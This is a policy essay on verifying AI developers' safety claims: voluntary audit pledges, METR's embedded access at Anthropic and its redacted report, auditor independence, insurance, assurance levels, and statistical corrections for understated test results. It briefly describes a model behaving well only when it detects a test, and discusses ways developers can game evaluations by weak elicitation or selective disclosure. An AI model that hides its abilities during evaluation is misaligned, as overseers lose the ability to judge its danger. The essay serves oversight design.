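AI developers will have outside auditors much sooner under the White House accord than under the Illinois law. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord in September 2026 without deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that, by 31 December, each company has promised to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

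The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards those auditors might apply, and each company will write its own standards. The auditors can report whether a company keeps its promises, but they will have no common standard for judging whether those promises are adequate.

The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have no deadline for completing an audit. A company could keep its promise by hiring a reputable firm in December for a narrow audit that excludes its dangerous-capability tests. A regulator should not give a developer's results extra weight merely because the developer has an auditor. The regulator could ask to see the contract, which would show what the auditor may examine, whether the fee depends on the result, and who can stop publication.

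In the accord's favour, six competitors have accepted the same dates, and it took under four months to get from a general promise to a deadline. Illinois developers, by comparison, have until 2028. If the first contracts are weak, lawmakers will at least have examples to work from when they write compulsory rules.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given its evaluators more access than any of these rules clearly require. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

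Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom bank regulators place inside the largest banks.

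Under these terms, Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes, a change METR had wanted since at least May. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

The case for embedding an outside team is that it can find problems other outsiders could not easily find, such as the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so a trusted outsider should see the material and report a reasoned conclusion.

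A good evaluation requires more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, published on 5 November, shows what auditors can learn with high access and how little of it may reach the public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

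METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Part of the estimate comes from a composite of many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method mattered more than that uncertainty. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

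The rest of the grounds are harder to examine, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR began the assessment two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", the level of its warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

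The public statement was accurate, but readers could not have told from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. A figure of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold of 2, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. A regulator needs to know how far the figure is from the threshold, as well as which side the developer says it is on.

### What a regulator can infer from the conclusion alone

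A regulator that cannot see the evidence has to judge the reviewer instead. Suppose the regulator starts with a 30% chance that a developer has crossed a threshold. If it can follow the reviewer's reasoning and finds it sound, it might expect the verdict to be right 90% of the time, whether or not the developer has crossed the threshold. If the reasoning is hidden, it might think the reviewer equally likely to be right 90% of the time or only 50%. It would then expect the verdict to be right 70% of the time.

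| Reviewer's verdict | Chance of a crossing if the reasoning is visible | Chance of a crossing if it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 79% | 50% |
| Not crossed | 5% | 16% |

Hiding the reasoning makes both verdicts less informative. This is more dangerous when the verdict is reassuring, because the remaining chance of a crossing is more than three times as high. The regulator could narrow the gap with a track record for the reviewer, but METR's five verdicts on Anthropic cannot provide one.

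A second reviewer would also help. Brinsa reports that METR's team was not unanimous. If another group read the same material and reached the same view, the regulator could worry less about one team's judgement, but it would still have to consider errors in the material.

An auditor's finding usually deserves more trust when the developer dislikes it, because the developer had reason to contest it. METR's view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its warning threshold is not clearly against Anthropic's interest, though it seems to be, because the company has been urging the industry to slow down and evidence of rapid progress supports that position. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's assessment of the acceleration.

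The public evidence may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic removed what would most help competitors, which probably includes the techniques that speed up research most. If so, the published evidence makes the acceleration look smaller than the full evidence did. A regulator who recalculated the estimate from the published evidence could be further from the truth than one who accepted METR's figure.

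Others have already used the figure to make forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human researchers, less than a year away. That forecast relies on an estimate with a wide range and on evidence that readers cannot check.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on 27 November. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still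 assessing.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He conceded that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in private.

Byrne has the stronger argument, since a committee that keeps the report confidential does not pass it to competitors. The company could reasonably fear a leak, since each new reader adds some risk, but it could reduce that risk by letting members read the report in a secure room without taking copies. A regulator would also know what to request, because METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If a developer refuses even a secure reading, the regulator can assume the evidence is unfavourable.

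### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges argues that METR fails any serious version of that test. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties to a client would generally have to withdraw.

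The next objection concerns money. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens for using their models, which Gyges counts as something of value. METR confirms on its website that companies provide access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

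Gyges doubts that METR could do the job even if it were fully independent, because it has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment supports this point, since it took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, to examine one question at one company.

METR repeatedly criticized Anthropic's evidence, which counts somewhat against the charge of bias, since a captured reviewer would probably have been less critical. But METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall view of the risk every time, and nobody knows whether a reviewer without those ties would have done so.

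The strongest part of Gyges's case, which holds regardless of friendships or grants, is that Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. METR would lose no fee, but it would lose the access that this kind of work depends on, which gives Anthropic some of the power that a carbon project owner has over a verifier it pays. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information during the autumn assessment.

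METR described its early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude more modestly than the comparison with bank inspectors implies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its priority was to develop methods that others, including governments, could use. METR has since gained far more access but no more authority. If it finds something alarming, it can publish a warning, but Anthropic decides what to do.

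Anthropic has sometimes acted on such criticism. It revised its first risk report after METR questioned an answer about training, and later gave up its veto. Both changes let outsiders learn more. Neither cost the company much, so they are weak evidence of what it would do if METR found a reason to delay a profitable model.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, is an older example of a watchdog with a single backer. Its money comes through an independent trust, but Meta is the trust's only contributor. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, finds that this has not compromised the Board's independence but leaves its future vulnerable. It suggests that companies whose products impose social costs should help to pay.

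If several AI developers paid into one fund, no single company could threaten an evaluator's income. Random assignment and central payment of auditors did much the same in Gujarat's pollution audits. Evaluators would still need a legal right of access to developers, which a developer should not be able to withdraw after a bad review.

### Insurers instead of hired auditors

Some lawyers and policymakers would give private verifiers a much larger role. In the model AI Frontiers describes, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses several verification organisations, which compete to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield calls this approach "regulatory markets". Its supporters argue that officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules soon become outdated, whereas competing private bodies can keep their standards current.

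The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Verifiers could then win business by being lenient rather than rigorous, because developers benefit from easy certification. The carbon market gives this objection considerable support.

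The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger loses money when the model causes harm, so it has a reason to examine developers closely and charge risky ones more. A developer could still shop around for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that won its business by ignoring the risk would have to pay the claims. The premium would also reflect how much the insurer discounts the developer's account of its own safety.

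This should work best for harms frequent enough for insurers to learn from, such as small data breaches, and less well for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million, so it has little reason to spend more than that finding out how dangerous the model is.

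Insurers' mistakes would also take a long time to show. At a 1% annual risk, there is a 90% chance of ten years without a claim, and throughout that time an insurer that had assumed no risk would seem to be right. Compulsory insurance would help by giving someone other than the developer a financial reason to be sceptical, but it could not replace a direct check on the most severe risks.

### The case for government verification

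In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's mix of disclosure and government checks. They argue that developers should design their own safety practices because developers hold much of the technical expertise. Early rules may entrench bad policies, while late ones may leave the public exposed. The report presents California's mix as a way out of this dilemma, and says the state's law generates evidence that later laws can use.

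A public body does not depend on developers for business, and a law can give it access that a developer cannot revoke. It can also read material that would be risky to publish, and doing so would have settled the dispute over METR's report. None of the private arrangements has all three advantages.

A legal power to verify a developer's figures doesn't make them more credible until someone uses it, and regulators have limited capacity to do so. The EU's AI Office has few evaluators, and Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI. The state also still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

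Governments would recruit from the same small pool of experts as the developers. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Neither move casts doubt on the report, but a regulator that depends on a few experts could lose them to the companies they were checking.

A mixed system, modelled on the Gujarat reform, could combine the strengths of private and public evaluation. Private evaluators would run most of the tests, and a public body would choose the evaluators, guarantee their access, read their full reports and repeat some of their tests.

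### Four levels of assurance

If audits vary this much, a regulator needs a way to tell thorough ones from superficial ones. One proposal would grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. A podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the levels as ranging from baseline transparency to "treaty-grade verification", the standard that rival countries might demand of each other.

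Auditors at the lowest level examine a system for a limited time. Each level above that is more rigorous, and at the highest, auditors continuously verify the developer's claims with methods that should still work if the developer is trying to deceive them. The grade reflects how thoroughly the auditor looked and how much it had to take on trust. It does not measure how safe the model is, so a dangerous model could receive a high grade.

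The podcast calls the need to guard against deception the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software reduced emissions only when it detected an official test. An auditor who relies on records the developer has selected can find honest mistakes but may miss a deliberate omission. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test poses a similar problem, even if its developer is honest.

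How much extra weight regulators should give a higher audit grade depends on how common deception is. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 safety reports contain a serious honest mistake, and in a smaller number the developer conceals something. A basic audit catches 90% of the mistakes but only 10% of the concealment. A top-level audit catches 90% of both.

| Reports that conceal something | Wrong without an audit | Wrong after passing a basic audit | Wrong after passing a top-level audit |
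|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 1,000 | 22% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| 100 in 1,000 | 30% | 13.6% | 4.1% |

If developers rarely conceal safety problems, even a basic audit removes most of the errors, and a regulator could reasonably apply a much smaller discount to any report that passes one. If concealment is common, the share of passing reports that are wrong is more than three times as high with a basic audit as with a top-level one. Nobody has good figures for how often developers conceal safety problems, so regulators would have to set the initial discounts by judgement.

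A regulator could also require different levels of audit for different claims. A basic audit might be enough for the claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, since outsiders can test its abilities. Claims that a capable model has no hidden goals, or that safeguards cover every channel, need a higher level because they depend much more on what happens inside the company.

METR's November assessment would probably sit near the lower end of the scale, despite its unusual access. It lasted 11 weeks and relied on records and interviews, and Anthropic could decline requests. According to Brinsa, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and did not receive access to them. The embedded team's continuity moves the arrangement up the scale, but a regulator could not rely on METR's findings to rule out deception unless METR had powers that Anthropic could not withdraw.

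## Calculating an adjustment to a reported result

Thorough audits will stay rare for some time, so regulators will often have to act on a figure that nobody outside the company has checked. They can adjust that figure for one kind of error at a time. In an invented example, a developer has its model attempt a dangerous task 200 times and reports 40 successes, or 20%. The threshold for stronger safeguards is 35%.

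### Random error

The model may simply have been unlucky in those 200 attempts. The usual allowance for luck is a one-sided 95% upper bound, roughly the highest true rate that is still compatible with the result:

Upper bound = r + 1.645 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

Here r is the reported rate and n is the number of attempts. The standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so the bound is about 25%. The bound is one-sided because the regulator is only worried that the model is more dangerous than reported. If chance were the only source of error, the regulator could accept that the model is below the threshold.

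The formula doesn't work when a test records no failures, because the standard error is then zero. Suppose a safeguard blocks all 300 harmful requests in a test. If each request has a chance p of getting through, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the result is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. When there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

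These bounds assume that the trials are independent. If the 300 requests were ten attacks reworded 30 times each, and the rewording made no difference, the developer would in effect have run ten trials, and the bound would be 26%.

### The best of several runs

A regulator can also correct a result when the developer reports only its lowest run. If each run has a standard error of 4 points, the lowest of five runs is on average about 4.7 points too low.

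| Equally good runs | Average error if the developer reports only the most favourable |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 6.2 points |
| 50 | 9.0 points |

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes this habit in a simulation of the market for AI models. Each published benchmark score in the simulation is the highest noisy measurement so far, so it can rise through luck but never fall.

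In the invented case, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the lowest of five runs would be about 3.3 points too low and the corrected estimate would be about 23%. But the regulator can make this correction only if it knows how many runs there were. Demanding all five results would be better, because together they cover 1,000 attempts and reduce the standard error to about 1.3 points.

### Bias, estimated from paired tests

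To correct a bias such as weak elicitation, the regulator needs paired tests, which are still scarce. Suppose it has many of them, and that outsiders' results were on average 8 points higher than developers'. Suppose also that the gap varied between models with a standard deviation of 6 points, after allowing for random error in the tests. The best estimate for the new model rises from 20% to 28%, and the upper bound becomes:

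28 + 1.645 × √(2.8² + 6²) ≈ 39%

The bound is now above 35%, so the regulator must treat the model as possibly over the threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that it is over is about 15%. The regulator should not add a separate correction for selective reporting, because the 8-point gap already includes the effect of any selective reporting by developers in the past.

With few past pairs, the average gap and its spread are both uncertain. An approximate formula allows for this:

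Upper bound = r + b + t × √(r(1 − r)/n + s²(1 + 1/k))

b is the average gap, s is its spread and k is the number of past pairs. The multiplier t replaces 1.645 and comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives larger values when k is small. The table keeps the average gap at 8 points and the spread at 6.

| Past pairs | Upper bound for a reported 20% | Highest reported score that clears the 35% threshold |
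|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | None |
| 3 | 50% | 6% |
| 5 | 43% | 12% |
| 10 | 41% | 14.5% |
| Many | 39% | 16% |

With only two pairs, a regulator could not clear the model even if it scored zero. Most of the benefit comes from the first ten pairs, so a fairly small programme of outside tests could produce a usable estimate.

Extra attempts by the developer hardly lower the bound at this stage. Running 2,000 instead of 200 lowers it only from 39% to 38%. Halving the spread to 3 points, perhaps by fixing the harness and token budget in advance, lowers it to just under 35%. Consistency can matter more than being right on average. A developer whose results were always exactly 8 points too low would pass with a bound of 33%, while one whose results were right on average but varied by 10 points would fail with a bound of 37%.

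The past pairs also have to resemble the new test. A gap measured on long hacking tasks is a poor guide to the gap on a multiple-choice biology test. If outsiders mostly retest models they already suspect, the average gap will probably be too large, so the regulator should choose some models to retest at random.

Adding a fixed number of percentage points is crude when the reported score is near 0% or 100%. Going from 20% to 28% multiplies the odds of success by about 1.56. Applying the same multiplier to a reported 2% gives about 3%, whereas adding 8 points gives 10%. Only pairs of results with low scores could show which estimate is more accurate. Collecting more pairs will not correct an error that both testers share.

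Without paired tests, a developer can build caution into the test itself. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might do this. Recruited attackers try to get answers to harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take. It then estimates how many novices would give up when faced with that much work, and how much risk the model adds.

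The estimate is cautious only if the attackers are on average more competent than the novices they represent and the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use. The developer must also forecast the risk a month ahead, because the example allows a month to fix a newly discovered weakness. Outsiders can dispute each of these assumptions separately, but the caution in them compounds, as it did in the CDM's rules.

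### When silence is bad news

None of these formulas helps when the developer reports no result. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom argues that a decision-maker can still learn from the silence, and the economist Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year. Milgrom describes a "persuasion game" in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, can withhold information but cannot misreport it. If disclosure costs nothing and the decision-maker can detect withholding, the decision-maker assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the interested party does best by disclosing everything.

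In an invented example, five developers have models with danger scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the regulator at first assumes that any developer that doesn't publish has the average score, 50. The developers with 10 and 30 publish because their scores are better than that. The regulator then assumes the other three have their average score, 70, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The average of the last two is 80, so the developer with 70 also publishes. The regulator can then infer that the only silent developer has a score of 90.

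This chain breaks if the regulator cannot tell whether a developer that reports no result ran the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offers two theories of why managers withhold information whose release would not harm the business. In one, investors do not know whether the manager has any information to release.

In the example, suppose that only half of developers run the test, and that those who skip it have the same mix of models as those who run it. A silent developer may now simply not have run the test, so the regulator treats silence as a score of about 59. Developers with scores of 70 or 90 do better by staying silent. If 90% of developers run the test, the regulator treats silence as a score of about 76, and only developers with scores of 90 stay silent.

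Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firms have information to disclose. This supports a register in which developers log every safety test before they run it. A regulator could get much the same effect by naming tests that every developer must run and treating a missing result as a score above the threshold.

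The register should also record the number of attempts. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) presents a theoretical model in which a sender who can secretly omit data does well by exaggerating and then supplying records that fit the exaggeration. Suppose the AI model in the invented case actually made 1,000 attempts and succeeded in 400. The developer could hand over 40 of the successes and 160 of the failures. Every record would be genuine, but the success rate would appear to be 20%, and the upper bound of 25% would be well below the true rate of 40%.

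### Readers are not sceptical enough

Milgrom's argument also requires readers to draw the right conclusion from silence, and in experiments many do not. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers. They revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers assumed the withheld information was better than it was unless they got repeated feedback, and senders predicted this accurately on average. AI regulators seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out what a withheld test showed.

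Choosing which evidence to show can do more damage than hiding it. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) gave senders genuine but imperfect clues about a hidden number, which receivers tried to guess. Senders wanted the guess to be as high as possible. They could show at most one clue in some versions and at most three in others, and they had either exactly that many clues or a larger set of 10 or 50 to choose from.

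Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more clues to choose from, but they still guessed too high. Their mistakes were about as large for hand-picked evidence as for hidden evidence, but hand-picking distorted their guesses more overall because it was far more common. A minority of senders were more honest than the theory predicts and held back flattering clues when the true number was low.

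Requiring a developer to publish a fixed number of results therefore achieves little when it has many to choose from. A developer that has run 50 tests and must report three can pick the three best. The players knew how many clues the sender had, but outsiders usually do not know how many tests a developer has run. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while under-reporting safety risks.

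Publishing one bad result may also earn a developer too much trust. In the *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* experiment, senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. They expected receivers to be more suspicious of a missing attribute, especially if they had disclosed the other, but receivers were not. A regulator that decides in advance how to score missing results does not have to rely on its staff to be suspicious enough.

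### What banks did with their own risk models

Bank regulators have long experience with self-reported risk. Banks must fund part of their lending with their own capital so that they can absorb losses, and riskier loans require more capital. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks can use supervisor-approved models of their own to estimate each borrower's chance of default. A lower estimate reduces the capital the bank needs.

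German banks moved their loans to this system one portfolio at a time, so two banks could be lending to the same company while only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared estimates for the same company in the same year. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22–29% lower, enough to cut the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5–17.5%.

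The estimates were also lower than the default rates that followed. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76% more. Banks understated risk most where doing so saved them the most capital. They also charged higher interest on the loans with the low estimates, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, and they acknowledge that part of the bias could be unintentional. For example, a bank might win most of its new business from companies that its model happened to rate too favourably.

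Supervisors had approved the models but missed the pattern because they assessed models one at a time, which left them with little data on each, and could not see the interest rates. An AI regulator that reviews each system card separately could miss a consistent bias in the same way, so it should pool its evidence across models and developers.

American bank regulators can compare different banks' risk estimates for the same loan, because banks often share large loans and each reports its own estimate. AI regulators lack paired estimates on this scale. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) studied 15 banks and 14,870 loans and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same loan. For a typical loan, the difference could change the risk-weighted amount, on which the capital requirement is based, by 33%.

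This method shows which banks are optimistic compared with the others, but not whether all of them are too optimistic. AI regulators could try it without waiting for more outside evaluators by having several developers test the same open-weight model with their usual methods. Developers might take more care than usual, though, or try to guess what the others would report. Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons could lead banks to guess in this way.

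### A floor under the developer's own estimate

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded to over-optimistic models in 2017 with a rule called the output floor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623* (2024) explains that banks' own models tend to underestimate risk. It therefore limits how much a bank can save by using one. The British version, in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Output floor*, uses this formula for risk-weighted assets:

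Result = the higher of M and 0.725 × S

A bank must use the larger of two figures. The first is its total under all the methods it has permission to use, including its own models. The second is 72.5% of its total under a standard method, for which regulators fix the assumptions. If the standard method gives 100 and the permitted methods give 50, the bank must use 72.5. If the permitted methods give 80, it uses 80.

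There is little evidence yet on how well the floor works, because countries are still introducing it. Britain plans to start in January 2027 and apply it fully by 2030, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025). In an older projection from *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, the floor constrains almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021.

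For AI, S could be the score on a standard test for which the regulator fixes the harness, the token budget and the scoring. M would be the developer's own estimate, which is 20% in the invented case. If the model scores 60% on the standard test, the floor is 43.5%, which puts the model over the 35% threshold, while a score of 40% gives a floor of 29%, which leaves it below. With this floor, a model that scored above about 48% on the standard test would be over the threshold whatever evidence the developer supplied.

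The floor's main advantage is that the regulator can use it before it has many paired tests, because it doesn't require an estimate of the developer's bias. But it does require a good standard test. If that test gave only 15%, because it also failed to draw out the model's abilities, the floor would be 11%, too low to change the developer's reported 20%. Banking's standard method has had problems too. The EU regulation says the version then in use for loans overstated some risks and understated others.

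The figure of 72.5% has no special meaning for AI, so regulators would have to choose their own. They should also apply the floor to each danger separately, because being bad at hacking does not make a model safer in biology. Banks apply the floor to their total, which lets a cautious estimate in one area offset an optimistic one in another.

### Will developers game the formula?

A developer that knows the formula can aim for a reported score that will pass after the adjustment. In the invented case with many past pairs, a reported score of 16% would pass and 20% would not. The developer could probably lower its score from 20% to 16% by giving the model a smaller token budget, without falsifying anything.

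Behn and colleagues see their results as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They doubt that the problem would disappear if supervisors wrote the risk models themselves. Colliard (2013), in *Rational blinders*, uses a theoretical model to show that raising capital requirements to compensate for optimistic risk models can make the problem worse. Banks lend less, and this encourages more of them to adopt optimistic models. A larger margin for AI developers could similarly increase the reward for a flattering test.

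Keeping the formula secret would prevent some gaming, but developers and the public could not challenge a bad formula. Regulators can instead publish it and keep updating the gap with new paired tests. If developers start to understate their results by another 4 points, those tests will show an average gap of 12 points instead of 8, and regulators will make a larger adjustment to the next model's result. This works only if developers do not know which models outsiders will retest.

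Keeping the test questions private may also help. When Dave and colleagues simulated hiding a benchmark's questions and weighting, scores moved closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. They intended the simulation to generate hypotheses, so it is weak evidence about how real developers would respond.

### Does a heavy discount punish candour?

Suppose two developers have identical models that would succeed 28% of the time under thorough testing. One tests thoroughly and reports 28%, while the other reports 20%. If the regulator adds 8 points to both results, the candid developer's estimate is 36%, which is over the threshold, and the other's is 28%. A uniform discount causes the same unfairness among carbon projects.

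The regulator can reduce it by giving more weight to a developer's own record as paired tests accumulate:

Gap for this developer = (k × own average + m × industry average) / (k + m)

In this formula, k is the number of the developer's own pairs, and m determines how quickly the regulator moves away from the industry average. With m = 4, a developer whose results have matched outsiders' on average would start with an adjustment of 8 points, which would fall to 4 after four pairs and 2 after 12. Insurers use similar formulas to set premiums for customers with short claims histories.

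Developers also need a reason to report bad results. Plosser and Santos cite work by Kaplow and Shavell, who found that the expected punishment has to exceed the cost of reporting. If a high score would cost a developer €50 million in delays, and an outside test has a 20% chance of exposing a false low score, the penalty would have to be more than €250 million. With a 50% chance of exposure, a penalty above €100 million would be enough, so more frequent checks allow smaller fines.

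A developer that finds and reports its own mistake should receive a smaller penalty than one whose mistake is found by an outsider. Otherwise, developers will have little reason to look for mistakes. The regulator should still correct the estimate in full, because the model is equally dangerous no matter who found the mistake.

### How many false alarms are too many?

In the invented case with many past pairs, the model has about a 15% chance of being over the threshold. A regulator that treated 1,000 such models as dangerous would raise about 850 false alarms, and one that cleared them all would miss about 150 dangerous models.

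If those are the only choices, caution is worthwhile when missing a danger is more than about six times as harmful as a false alarm. A 95% bound is stricter because it triggers an alarm whenever the chance of a crossing is above 5%, which makes sense if missing a danger is at least 19 times as harmful. The UN's national inventory factors, which allow a one-in-four chance of error in the country's favour, imply a ratio of only three. A ratio of 19 may be too low for a biological weapon and too high for a minor fraud, so a regulator should choose the confidence level separately for each danger.

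The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the regulator does next. Ordering an outside test is much less disruptive than stopping a release, and it could settle the question. Suppose an outside tester who fully elicits the model makes 200 attempts and succeeds in 27% of them. The upper bound on the success rate would be 32%, and the regulator could clear the model. If the tester succeeded in 33%, the bound would be about 38%, and the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards or produce better evidence.
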